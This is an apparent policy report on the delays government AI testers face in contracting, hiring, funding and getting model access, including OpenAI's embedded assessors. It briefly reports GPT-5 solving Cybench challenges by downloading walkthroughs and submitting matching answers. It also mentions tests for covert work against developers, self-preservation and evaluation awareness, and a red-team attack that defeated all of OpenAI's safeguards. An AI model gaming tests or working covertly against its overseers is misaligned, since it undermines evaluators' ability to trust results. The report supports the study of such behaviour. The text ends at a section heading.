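After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated on site at OpenAI, at first for two days and eventually for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

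In September, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and give them "employee-like access". OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Time inside OpenAI | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
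| METR | No public length | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own October proposal |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | No public length | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

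Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, according to the newsletter writer thezvi, who quotes OpenAI's announcement.

Six weeks contain 30 weekdays, though Transluce's six weeks include Christmas and New Year. Apollo's four months are more than four times the 20-day norm. But these stays aren't tied to the release of a particular model, so they aren't access windows in the sense used so far. OpenAI could release one or more models while Apollo is still working.

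OpenAI makes these agreements with each assessor, and no government is a party to them, so there is no solicitation or public award and the official lead time doesn't apply. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary deal in which the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

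Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms don't provide for sharing the full version with a government testing body, so officials may see only the public one, which won't include results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

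Apollo can also explain its limits in public, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way.

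Critics say this isn't employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start cautiously, but there were no standards in September either, when Altman made his promise.

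The arrangement was in dispute within three weeks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of not giving the access it had promised. He said the company had interpreted the whole evaluation as covering only the reinforcement learning stage of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Chen, the assessors have access to the company's largest training run so far, along with its transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how restrictive the limit is.

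Nightingale's researchers predicted in a memo that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports the same concern. If they are right, Apollo will have roughly the same result after four months as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 after less than 12 days.

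## How many releases pass during one award, and does signing in advance help?

A government that takes as long as NIST took to sign its chemical and biological agreements can expect two or three models to set new records before it signs. If it takes as long as the EU AI Office's tender, it can expect about four. A standing contract cuts the wait for later models from months to weeks. But testers often have a model for only a week before release, so the order usually still has to be in place before the model arrives.

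### Two ratios

A lead time means little until it is set against the speed of model releases, and two simple ratios do that:

releases per award = procurement lead time ÷ release interval

windows per award = procurement lead time ÷ access window

If windows per award is above 1, officials can't finish buying a model before the next one is released, even if they issue the solicitation on the day the model arrives.

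For a routine order, the lead time is 18 days, GAO's median for defence orders under $10 million. For a large competition, it is 224 days, the latest average for full services competitions at the Navy's aircraft office. NIST's agreements took 114 days.

The advance notice of 28 April 2025 probably didn't open bidding on the EU tender, since the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the AI Office would "soon be looking for" contractors. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) described the call as open on 17 July, which is a firmer start date. Technopolis Group, one of the winners, announced its work in *AI safety project work* (2026) on 6 February, 204 days later. The true lead time is longer if bidding opened before 17 July, and shorter if the Commission signed well before the firm announced its work.

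| Purchase | Lead time | Releases per award, at one record every 49 days | Windows per award, at 7 days | Windows per award, at 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine order | 18 days | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| NIST agreements | 114 days | 2.3 | 16 | 4.1 |
| EU tender | About 204 days | 4.2 | 29 | 7.3 |
| Large competition | 224 days | 4.6 | 32 | 8.0 |

A new leader appears on Epoch's index every 49 days on average. Government testers typically get seven days of access, and METR's first access to GPT-5 came 28 days before its release.

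OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together released one notable model about every seven days in 2026, so the seven-day column also gives the number of notable releases per award. That number is 16 for a wait as long as NIST's and 29 for one as long as the EU's.

### The releases that really came out

These are averages, and the actual releases could have come in clusters or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a week before NIST signed its agreements, and the model took the top place on Epoch's index.

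At least one model besides GPT-5 very probably took the lead while NIST was choosing its suppliers. The longest lead since GPT-4's was o1's, which lasted just over three months. GPT-5 came out 107 days, or three and a half months, after the solicitation. If no other model had taken the lead in that time, the model leading in April would have stayed there longer than o1 did. The count for NIST is therefore very probably at least two, in line with the 2.3 in the table.

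The same reasoning gives a looser minimum for the EU tender. GPT-5 came out three weeks after BABL AI's report, and the 183 days between its release and Technopolis's announcement are too long for one model to have stayed in the lead. There were therefore at least two records, and the average suggests four. OpenAI and Anthropic alone released at least six models of interest to testers in that period: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the day before Technopolis's announcement.

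### How much the choice of dates matters

The counts change a great deal with the start date. The table below uses the same two purchases throughout.

| Count runs from | To | Days | New records (÷ 49) | Notable releases (÷ 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's market research | First known order | At least 343 | 7.0 | 49 |
| NIST's market research | Agreements | At least 279 | 5.7 | 40 |
| NIST's solicitation | Agreements | 114 | 2.3 | 16 |
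| NIST's final deadline for quotes | Agreements | 58 | 1.2 | 8 |
| EU advance notice | First dated winner's announcement | 284 | 5.8 | 41 |
| EU call open | First dated winner's announcement | About 204 | 4.2 | 29 |
| EU deadline for offers | First dated winner's announcement | 165 | 3.4 | 24 |

Between one and 49 models came out while NIST was buying its chemistry and biology tests, depending on the counting method. Critics of government buying could cite the higher figure, and defenders of the contracting office the lower one. The last column is the least reliable because its weekly pace comes from 2026, while NIST did most of its buying in 2025.

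The first row is the most useful for a testing body. It covers the time from when NIST knew what it needed to when a supplier had an order, and it counts the models most likely to make old tests too easy. The seven records in that row are a lot to miss. The 2.3 measures only how the contracting office performed once it had a solicitation ready.

### Too late for the model on the desk

An 18-day order can be completed well within the time between two record-setting models, but it takes more than twice as long as a one-week access window. Even the British government's quick direct award for the International AI Safety Report took 26 days from notice to notice, nearly four times as long as that window.

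Even a longer window leaves little time to both buy and test. The American executive order allows up to 30 days. The European norm of 20 business days of testing takes 28 calendar days, which would leave two days for buying anything. If placing an order took 18 days, the supplier's staff would have 12 days to get their accounts and do the work.

A purchase that starts when a model arrives will nearly always finish too late to help test that model. Testing may still be on time, because staff can run the tests they already have. Whether a missing contract hurts them depends on whether they need something from a supplier the week the model arrives, which can't be determined from the ratio of award time to the time between releases.

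### What a testing body can use again

A late purchase does much less harm if testers can use it for the next ten models. NIST's market research notice on chemical and biological testing, which lists six tasks, gives a good idea of how much of the work can be reused. Question sets, new ways of measuring dangerous abilities, and new methods for assessing models' skill at biological design can be reused across releases, but red-teaming and running the tests before and after release have to be repeated for every model.

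A laboratory can reuse its protocol and recruitment method from one uplift study to the next, but each result describes only the model that the volunteers used. NIST wanted to build automated benchmarks from these results so that testers could check later models for the same ability without running another laboratory study each time.

The cyber list focused even more on products that last. Besides scored tasks and simulated networks, NIST wanted evaluation protocols, software that generates new tasks, and software that turns existing material, such as public code, into tests. None of the seven items involved testing one particular model. The software for producing tests is probably the best long-term purchase, because staff can use it to replace tests that have become too easy for newer models.

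The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice similarly calls for workshops that produce risk scenarios and thresholds, and for new evaluation tools that remain private to the Commission.

### How fast tests go out of date

Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, became a less reliable test as models improved. NIST reports that CAISI found models solving some of the challenges by finding the answers online. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded published walkthroughs, searched them for text in the format of the answer, and submitted what it found. Only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded this way, and GPT-5 did so more often. The walkthroughs did not compromise the test while models were too weak to find and use them.

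Testers can deal with that kind of leak by cutting off internet access, or by reading the transcripts and throwing out the affected runs, but they can't do much about a test that has become too easy. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete every task in Cybench. The Forum is an industry body, but a perfect score is easy to interpret. Researchers published Cybench in August 2024, so it could tell the strongest models apart for less than two years. It probably stopped being very informative even earlier, when models were solving most of the tasks.

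Private tests also become too easy as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a version of GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network that UK AISI had built. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* says that existing cyber benchmarks are "gradually becoming saturated across frontier models". Irregular had a reason to say this because it was introducing its own benchmark, but the Cybench result supports the claim.

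Having few usable tests also makes results less certain. CAISI estimated the cyber ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. NIST says that this gave K3 a wider confidence interval than the other models, whose scores came from more tasks and more areas of hacking. A rough calculation shows why. If a model succeeds about half the time and the tasks are independent, 41 tasks leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Four times as many tasks would halve it. (CAISI's own method is more elaborate than this.)

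Other purchases stay useful for longer. An expert who wrote last year's questions can write harder ones this year. Britain bought something similar for the safety report. In *International Resource* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sought an organisation able to identify and recruit the experts needed. A hosting service for open-weight models also lasts for the whole contract, though each new model needs its own setup. CAISI needs such a service to do the evaluations that the administration's AI Action Plan assigned to it, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*.

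A slow award delays the first use of a question set but doesn't shorten its useful life, because experts usually write the questions after the award. It can also make the specification outdated if officials fixed the details at the start. NIST avoided some of that risk by signing agreements for work "on an as needed basis", which let it decide later what to order.

### A worked example

Suppose a testing body issues a solicitation for outside red-teamers on day 0, the day a new record-setting model comes out. Their work has to start again with each model. The award takes 130 days, GAO's 2022 median for a new standing contract under $50 million. The contract runs for one year, another record-setting model comes out every 49 days, and each task order takes 18 days. For simplicity, the red-teamers start work as soon as they have an order.

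New models come out on days 49 and 98, while the body is still waiting. It can place its first order when the contract begins on day 130, so the red-teamers start on the original model on day 148, a day after the fourth model comes out.

Eight models come out during the contract year, between day 147 and day 490. The body can order work on seven of them. The last one comes out five days before the contract ends, too late for an 18-day order.

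Here is how the delay for each model compares with two other ways of buying:

| Way of buying | Delay for the first model | Delay for each model released during the contract | Average over the first ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new competition for every model | 130 days | No standing contract; 130 days each | 130 days |
| Standing contract, one order per model | 148 days | 18 days | 42 days |
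| Standing contract, one order open all year | 148 days | 0 days | 30 days |

The average for the standing contract includes the three models released before the award, with waits of 148, 99 and 50 days. The body would probably skip the older ones.

The difference between 18 days and zero is small compared with 130, but it determines whether any outside red-teaming can happen before release. If testers get a model a week early and place an order that day, the red-teamers start 11 days after the public release. If the body already has an open order with hours available, they can start the day the model arrives. However, the body has to pay for or reserve people's time before it knows which models will arrive.

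Renewal is where a one-year contract can go wrong. The gap between the old contract and its replacement is

gap = lead time − head start

or zero, if the head start is longer. A body that waits for the contract to end before it issues the next solicitation has no supplier from day 495 to day 625. It misses the models released on days 539 and 588, as well as the one from day 490. Over many years, it would have a contract for only 74% of the time (365 days out of every 495).

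Issuing the new solicitation 130 days early removes the gap if there are no delays. NIST's change of deadline added 39 days, and a similar delay would leave the body without a supplier for most of a release interval. NIST also spent months planning before it issued its solicitation. If a replacement took the 279 days that NIST needed from market research to agreements, the body would have to start on it 86 days into the one-year contract, before it knew much about the supplier's performance.

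Option years avoid most of this. With four one-year options, as in NIST's agreements, the same body runs one competition every five years and has a contract about 93% of the time, even if it starts each replacement late.

### Does a standing contract solve the problem?

The example assumes that an order takes 18 days, which is probably too short because automated supply purchases lower GAO's median. The only comparable figure from AI testing comes from SecureBio's order, which Federal Compass dates 64 days after the agreement. If orders took that long, a new record-setting model would come out before the order for the previous one took effect.

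The type of agreement may explain part of the wait. SecureBio has a basic ordering agreement, which leaves quantities and prices open, so officials still have to settle both for each order. Agencies save more time with a contract that fixes the supplier's rates, as long as the new work falls within the contract's scope.

The standing contract that HigherGov (2025) lists behind NIST's cyber order was 21 months old when the order began. Cooper (2023), in *3 Companies Awarded Spots on $125M NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services*, reported that NIST's draft had included five sample orders, on topics such as standards, software development and supply chains. None was about testing AI models, but NIST could still use the contract because it covers cybersecurity in general, which is broad enough to include hacking tests for AI.

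Biology questions wouldn't have fitted, and NIST had to hold a separate competition for them. Its notice for the chemical and biological purchase states that "there is no incumbent Contractor", so NIST had no existing contract to extend in the meantime. In March 2025, NIST did market research on tests of whether a model can do AI research or sabotage it, but no contract for them is publicly known. More than a dozen record-setting models have come out since then, and NIST may still not have bought the tests.

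A contract covering many kinds of test data, which NIST explored in autumn 2025, would make gaps like that less likely. But a broad contract attracts general suppliers, who may not include the best evaluators of biological risk.

The spending ceiling can also limit how much testing NIST orders. According to IC News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*, Signature Science's agreement covers specialised chemical and biological AI models as well as general-purpose ones, so the money has to pay for both. SecureBio's order was worth $331,800. If all five firms share a single $3 million ceiling, NIST can place nine orders of that size in five years, while about 37 record-setting models would come out. Nine orders would be enough for occasional new question sets, but far too few for separate outside red-teaming of each model. If each firm has its own $3 million ceiling, NIST could place 45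 such orders, enough for every record-setting model.

HigherGov's *NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services (CAPSS)* lists $13.6 million committed under the cyber contract, out of a $125 million ceiling, with 39% of the ordering period gone. At that rate, NIST would use less than a third of the ceiling by November 2028. But the ceiling only permits NIST to place orders, and it still needs the budget to spend the remaining $111 million on tests.

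Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026) reports that agencies across the government slowed new awards in fiscal 2025 and spent more through existing contracts. The average new order on a governmentwide contract rose from $394,000 to $429,000. SecureBio's order was slightly below the new average, and the cyber order, worth up to $2.1 million, was about five times the average. The figures don't include how long the orders took, so they don't show whether the shift to existing contracts made buying faster.

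A contract can also end just before a release. The cyber order's last listed day was 31 August 2026, three days before OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra. NIST may have extended the order or placed another one, since the broader contract accepts orders for two more years. Tests that Analygence had already delivered would still have worked on Astra, but if NIST didn't renew the order, nobody at the supplier was under contract to fix a broken task or write a harder one that week.

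## How long do staff, money, computing power and access agreements take to obtain?

A testing body with enough staff of its own could keep working between contracts, but hiring also takes time. The US Commerce Department, NIST's parent, took an average of 127 days to hire someone in fiscal 2024, 13 days longer than NIST took to sign its chemical and biological testing agreements. The American testing centre's budget didn't grow between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. It reached its first access agreements with developers about nine months after it was founded. Very few public dates are available for security clearances and computing power.

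### Hiring an American official

Federal hiring took an average of 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. OPM wants to cut the average to 80 days in fiscal 2026 and 2027. The average was 101.2 days in fiscal 2023, four days longer than in fiscal 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*.

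The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Human Capital Annual Report FY 2024* (2024) lists an average hiring time of 127 days, against a target of 80. The average covers staff as varied as patent examiners and weather forecasters, so NIST's could be quite different.

OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* measures the time from when a manager confirms the need for a hire to the new employee's first day. Like the procurement lead time, it omits earlier planning, so if a manager spends two months getting permission to fill a job, the official hiring time doesn't include them.

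The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), a guide to recruiting permitting officials, splits the government's average hiring time of 101 days into 55 days from the hiring request to an accepted offer and 46 days from then until the person starts. Even if a testing body had an accepted offer on the day it requested a hire, the average wait for the person to start would take up nearly all of the seven weeks that a record-setting model typically stays in the lead.

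CAISI has used a faster hiring route for at least one job, which involves evaluating biological AI models, including tools that design molecules. NIST looked for candidates using direct-hire authority, which it can use for occupations where OPM has found a critical need or a severe shortage of candidates. Under this authority, officials don't rate and rank applicants or give preference to veterans. The conditions NIST listed for the job include a drug test and a financial disclosure form, but no security clearance.

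The number of days this saves at NIST isn't public. It can only shorten the time before the offer, because a recruit still has to pass checks and leave another job. It also doesn't enlarge the pool of candidates. NIST wanted at least a year of specialised experience with biological AI models, and people with that experience can earn much more elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, made the same point about testing experts in general at a House hearing in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He would like such people to come for "tours of duty" rather than whole careers.

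Exemption from the normal hiring rules doesn't guarantee speed either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is exempt from the usual competitive hiring requirements, yet it averaged 148 days from identifying a vacancy to making an offer, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. That is nearly three times the 55 days the government as a whole took to reach an accepted offer. The commission's process has eight steps, most of which it presumably designed itself.

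Recruiting a whole technical team is slower at first. In late 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, a scheme to bring private-sector engineers into government, and its first recruit started work in May 2026, according to WTOP's *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reported that the scheme had hired nearly 500 engineers by late 2026. As with a standing contract, the first result seems to take a long time and later ones much less.

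### Security clearances

The invented testing body at the start of this report waited 140 days for a biologist with a security clearance. There is no public figure for how long CAISI would wait for a real one. The nearest evidence is from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and is trying to replace them. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said CISA probably needed around 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year. By September about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance, IBTimes UK reported.

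The size of that queue doesn't show how long each person waits. But 250 people is a large share of the 600 Mullin wanted, so clearances were holding up a good part of the hiring drive, even though CISA had waived its own limits on recruitment.

CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations, and its biological evaluator apparently didn't need a security clearance to start. Clearance delays are more likely to affect the classified cyber track that Executive Order 14409 created, and any CAISSI employee who needs to compare results with the intelligence agencies.

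### No vacancies at CAISSI

None of CAISSI's six teams was hiring when NIST updated the centre's careers page on 30 September 2026, so for now the centre can't hire anyone in 101 or 127 days. Once hiring reopens, a new evaluator might take about four months to arrive, if Commerce's average is any guide.

One other route is still open, through the Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in real workplaces. The team takes researchers through a National Academies programme with application rounds in February and August. Anyone who misses the August round has to wait six months for the next.

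NIST gives no reason for the lack of vacancies. One obvious possible reason is a shortage of money. Another is that federal agencies now have to coordinate an annual staffing plan with OPM and the White House budget office before they fill permanent jobs. A government template, *[Agency Name] Staffing Plan* (2025), gave agencies until 15 December 2025 to submit their plans. But agencies can update these plans during the year, and national security is one of the administration's hiring priorities, so the rule alone wouldn't have stopped CAISSI from recruiting evaluators.

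The centre is also losing people. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions departures but doesn't give a number. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the centre, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, though Transformer also described the American centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Total headcount is a poor way to compare testing bodies, particularly the EU AI Office, where many staff enforce the law rather than run tests. The number of people who can run an evaluation would be more useful, but none of the three bodies seems to publish it.

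### Hiring a British official

British departments took an average of 100 days to hire someone, counted from the job advert, according to *Civil service workforce* (2023) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The American figure is nearly identical, but its count starts earlier, when the manager confirms the need to hire. If both counts stop at the same point, the British process was slower.

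Later figures look much better. For recruitment campaigns that finished between April and June 2024, the median time for grades below the senior civil service ranged from 25 days in the fastest of 17 main departments to 69 in the slowest. For senior officials, it ranged from 20 to 70 days. The minister Georgia Gould gave these figures to Parliament in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Servants* (2024).

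The drop from 100 days to 69 or fewer is probably not all improvement, because the earlier figure is an average and the later ones are medians. Gould also didn't specify when the count starts or ends. Neither set of figures separates out UK AISI, which competes for machine-learning researchers and cyber experts with the companies it tests. It could recruit faster than the average department because it has money and a well-known mission, or slower because so few people qualify.

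### Money

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reported. Associated Press gave the same annual figure in November 2026, after the next fiscal year had begun, and said it was about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer reported that the British institute gets almost six times as much as CAISI, which implies a little under $60 million. Exchange rates or different budget years might explain the difference.

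The centre's budget of $10 million a year doesn't buy much. NIST's order with Analygence for cyber tests was worth up to $2.1 million, about a fifth of that budget if the centre paid for all of it. If one evaluator costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, a figure chosen only for illustration, the order at its full value would cost about as much as eight evaluators for a year. The whole budget would pay for 40 evaluators, leaving nothing for contracts or computing.

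An American agency that needs more money usually has to wait for the next annual budget. In June 2025 NIST sent Congress its request for the fiscal year starting that October. NIST (2025) proposed eliminating a $175 million manufacturing programme and requested no programme increases. If the centre had realised in November 2025 that newer models would need much more testing, its next regular chance of a bigger budget would have been October 2026, about eleven months later. Officials can sometimes move money between programmes sooner, but for a unit with a $10 million budget, that money has to come from another programme.

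Congress has started work on a longer-term funding increase. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill (H.R. 9363) that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre needed.

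A bill like this normally only authorises spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate appropriation. The bill will also lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats are due to take control of Congress then, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. That might not hurt the proposal, since the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, had said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. But if the bill lapses, its supporters will have to start again.

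### Who is in charge

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head in addition to his existing job.

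Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* noted that the Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's resignation and no date for naming a successor. The director's post was still open when Associated Press published its account on 8 November, 110 days after the news of Fall's departure. NIST, which is part of the department, took about as long to choose five suppliers.

Other officials share control of the centre, which makes it harder to tell who decides what. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report in The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had asked two White House officials, Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it in about April. The administration was also planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.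 Associated Press later reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The White House dismissed Cairncross, one of the two managers in that arrangement, on 19 November, according to IT Brew's *Changes in the White House and throughout the sector*. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is replacing him as cyber director, but it isn't clear whether she will also help run CAISSI.

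It is unclear how much testing the turmoil delayed. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in the summer that it was still testing models. The administration halted the centre's model assessment reports in June, and by August Congress was asking why. The chemistry benchmark DualChem did come out in October, but Scale AI published it. Without the reports, outsiders can't check whether the centre is testing models or doing so on time.

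Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have had less time or fewer people, but this evidence is slight and indirect. Developers decide what goes into a system card, and CAISI may have given them findings that neither side wanted to publish.

### Computing power

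Public dates exist for only one American purchase of computing power for model testing, a hosting service that CAISI planned to buy in 2026, and no award is known. The British government promised its institute priority use of publicly funded supercomputers when it founded the institute in 2023. There don't seem to be public figures for how long testers wait to use those machines or how much computing power either institute can use.

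Much of the computing power for testing a model before release doesn't need a separate purchase. When the developer runs the model on its own machines, testers get the computing power for its answers as soon as they get access to the model. If the developer caps the number of requests, it limits how many tests they can run in a week.

Testers of open-weight models could rent machines by the hour and start the same day if they already had an account, security approval and a budget. A testing body without these would have to go through the same steps as for any other purchase. Computing power itself therefore probably has no typical waiting time beyond the time needed to obtain the contract or the money.

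### Access agreements

The Biden administration founded the American institute in November 2023, and the institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, about nine months later, in August 2024. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that on 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute and gave it the task of making voluntary agreements with developers. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed about eleven months later, in May 2026.

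Neither interval measures how long negotiations took, because the institute was still recruiting in its first months and nobody has published the date on which talks with any developer began. The talks may have taken only weeks. By June 2025 the centre had two signed agreements to copy from, yet the next three took longer. This suggests the delay had less to do with the wording than with whether the companies, or the new administration, wanted agreements at all.

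According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements in the same month, without explanation. The agreements are probably still in force. Financial Express reported after Fall's resignation that the centre worked with all three companies as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Neither Executive Order 14409 nor any public description of these agreements includes a minimum number of days for testing. Like a standing contract, an access agreement saves both sides from settling terms for each new model. But under a voluntary agreement the developer decides when testing starts, so the government does not control the timing as it does when it places an order under a standing contract.

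UK AISI also relies on developers' goodwill, and there are no public dates for working out how long its access took to arrange. It has a memorandum of understanding with the American centre on sharing research and model testing, so findings in one country could make up for missing access in the other. The EU AI Office doesn't need an agreement, since the Commission can request access and set the deadline itself.

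Private testers have moved faster. OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors about two months after promising to bring them in. The companies that signed the White House Accord at the end of September have committed to hiring external auditors by the end of the year. They want an independent oversight committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027, about four months after the signing, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report. These arrangements do not give government testers access to models.

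### Delays by input

A dash means that no waiting time is public. The intervals count different things, as the third column explains.

| Input | Wait | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employee | 101 days | Average, fiscal 2024, from confirmed need to first day | OPM |
| US Commerce Department employee | 127 days | Average, fiscal 2024 | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| Accepted offer to first day, US | 46 days | Government average; already part of the 101 days | Federation of American Scientists |
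| UK civil servant | 100 days | Average, from job advert | National Audit Office |
| UK civil servant, below senior grades | 25 to 69 days | Range of departments' medians, April to June 2024 | Cabinet Office |
| New evaluator at CAISSI | – | No team was hiring on 30 September 2026 | NIST |
| Security clearance for a tester | – | About 250 people were waiting at CISA in September 2026 | IBTimes UK |
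| Permanent director for CAISSI | At least 110 days | From Fall's resignation to 8 November 2026, with the post still open | Bennet; Associated Press |
| Larger budget for CAISI | No increase in three fiscal years | $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | FedScoop |
| Computing power, US and UK | – | – | – |
| First two US access agreements | About 9 months | From the institute's founding to signature, August 2024 | Investing News Network for the start |
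| Next three US access agreements | About 11 months | From Lutnick's instruction to signature, May 2026 | Investing News Network for the start |
| UK access to unreleased models | – | – | – |
| EU access to a model | – | The Commission sets a deadline in each case | Article 92 of the AI Act |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | About 2 months | From public promise to the first four names | OpenAI |

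## Is contracting the delay that holds testing up?

Faster contracting would have changed little for British tests of Anthropic's models or American tests of open-weight models, two of the four cases below. It might have improved the other two, American tests for chemical and biological risks and the EU AI Office's preparations for enforcing the AI Act.

To test whether contracting is the binding constraint, we can imagine removing its delay in two ways. In the narrow version, the government signs the contract on the day it issues the solicitation. In the wide version, it signs on the day it first makes its need public, which also removes the time spent on planning and market research. The wide version counts some delays as contracting delays even though a contracting office doesn't cause them, such as a change of government. If only the wide version changes the result, a faster contracting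 office wouldn't have been enough.

### UK AISI and a window of a few days

UK AISI got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before the model's release. According to the Future of Life Institute, UK AISI looked for behaviour such as self-preservation and awareness of being evaluated, and changed features of its test scenarios to check what was driving the results. It had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

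The institute's own staff did this work, and neither test is known to have waited for a purchase, so removing the contracting delay would not have made the tests start sooner. It probably wouldn't have made them better either, although the institute may have wanted outside specialists and not said so.

The same institute's work with a longer window suggests that removing the limit on access would have helped. The institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out on 7 August, a period of 68 to 98 days depending on when in May it started. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute received prototype safeguards, model versions with certain guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. When the institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the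 safeguard and the institute tried again. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that one of the institute's attacks got past every layer of protection.

The comparison is imperfect because the GPT-5 work concerned safeguards while the Sonnet 4.5 work concerned the model's own behaviour, and because the account of the GPT-5 work comes from a company that benefits from looking cooperative. Still, three days is too short for any tester to go through several rounds of attack and repair.

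More staff or money would have helped less. Extra people can run more tests side by side, but they can't start a second round before they have the results of the first. Even the quickest automated tests take up to a few days to run, according to the AI Security Institute, and checking and reporting the results take more time. Legal authority could have helped if it had guaranteed a minimum testing period, which Britain has no power to demand.

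### CAISI and GPT-5's chemical and biological risks

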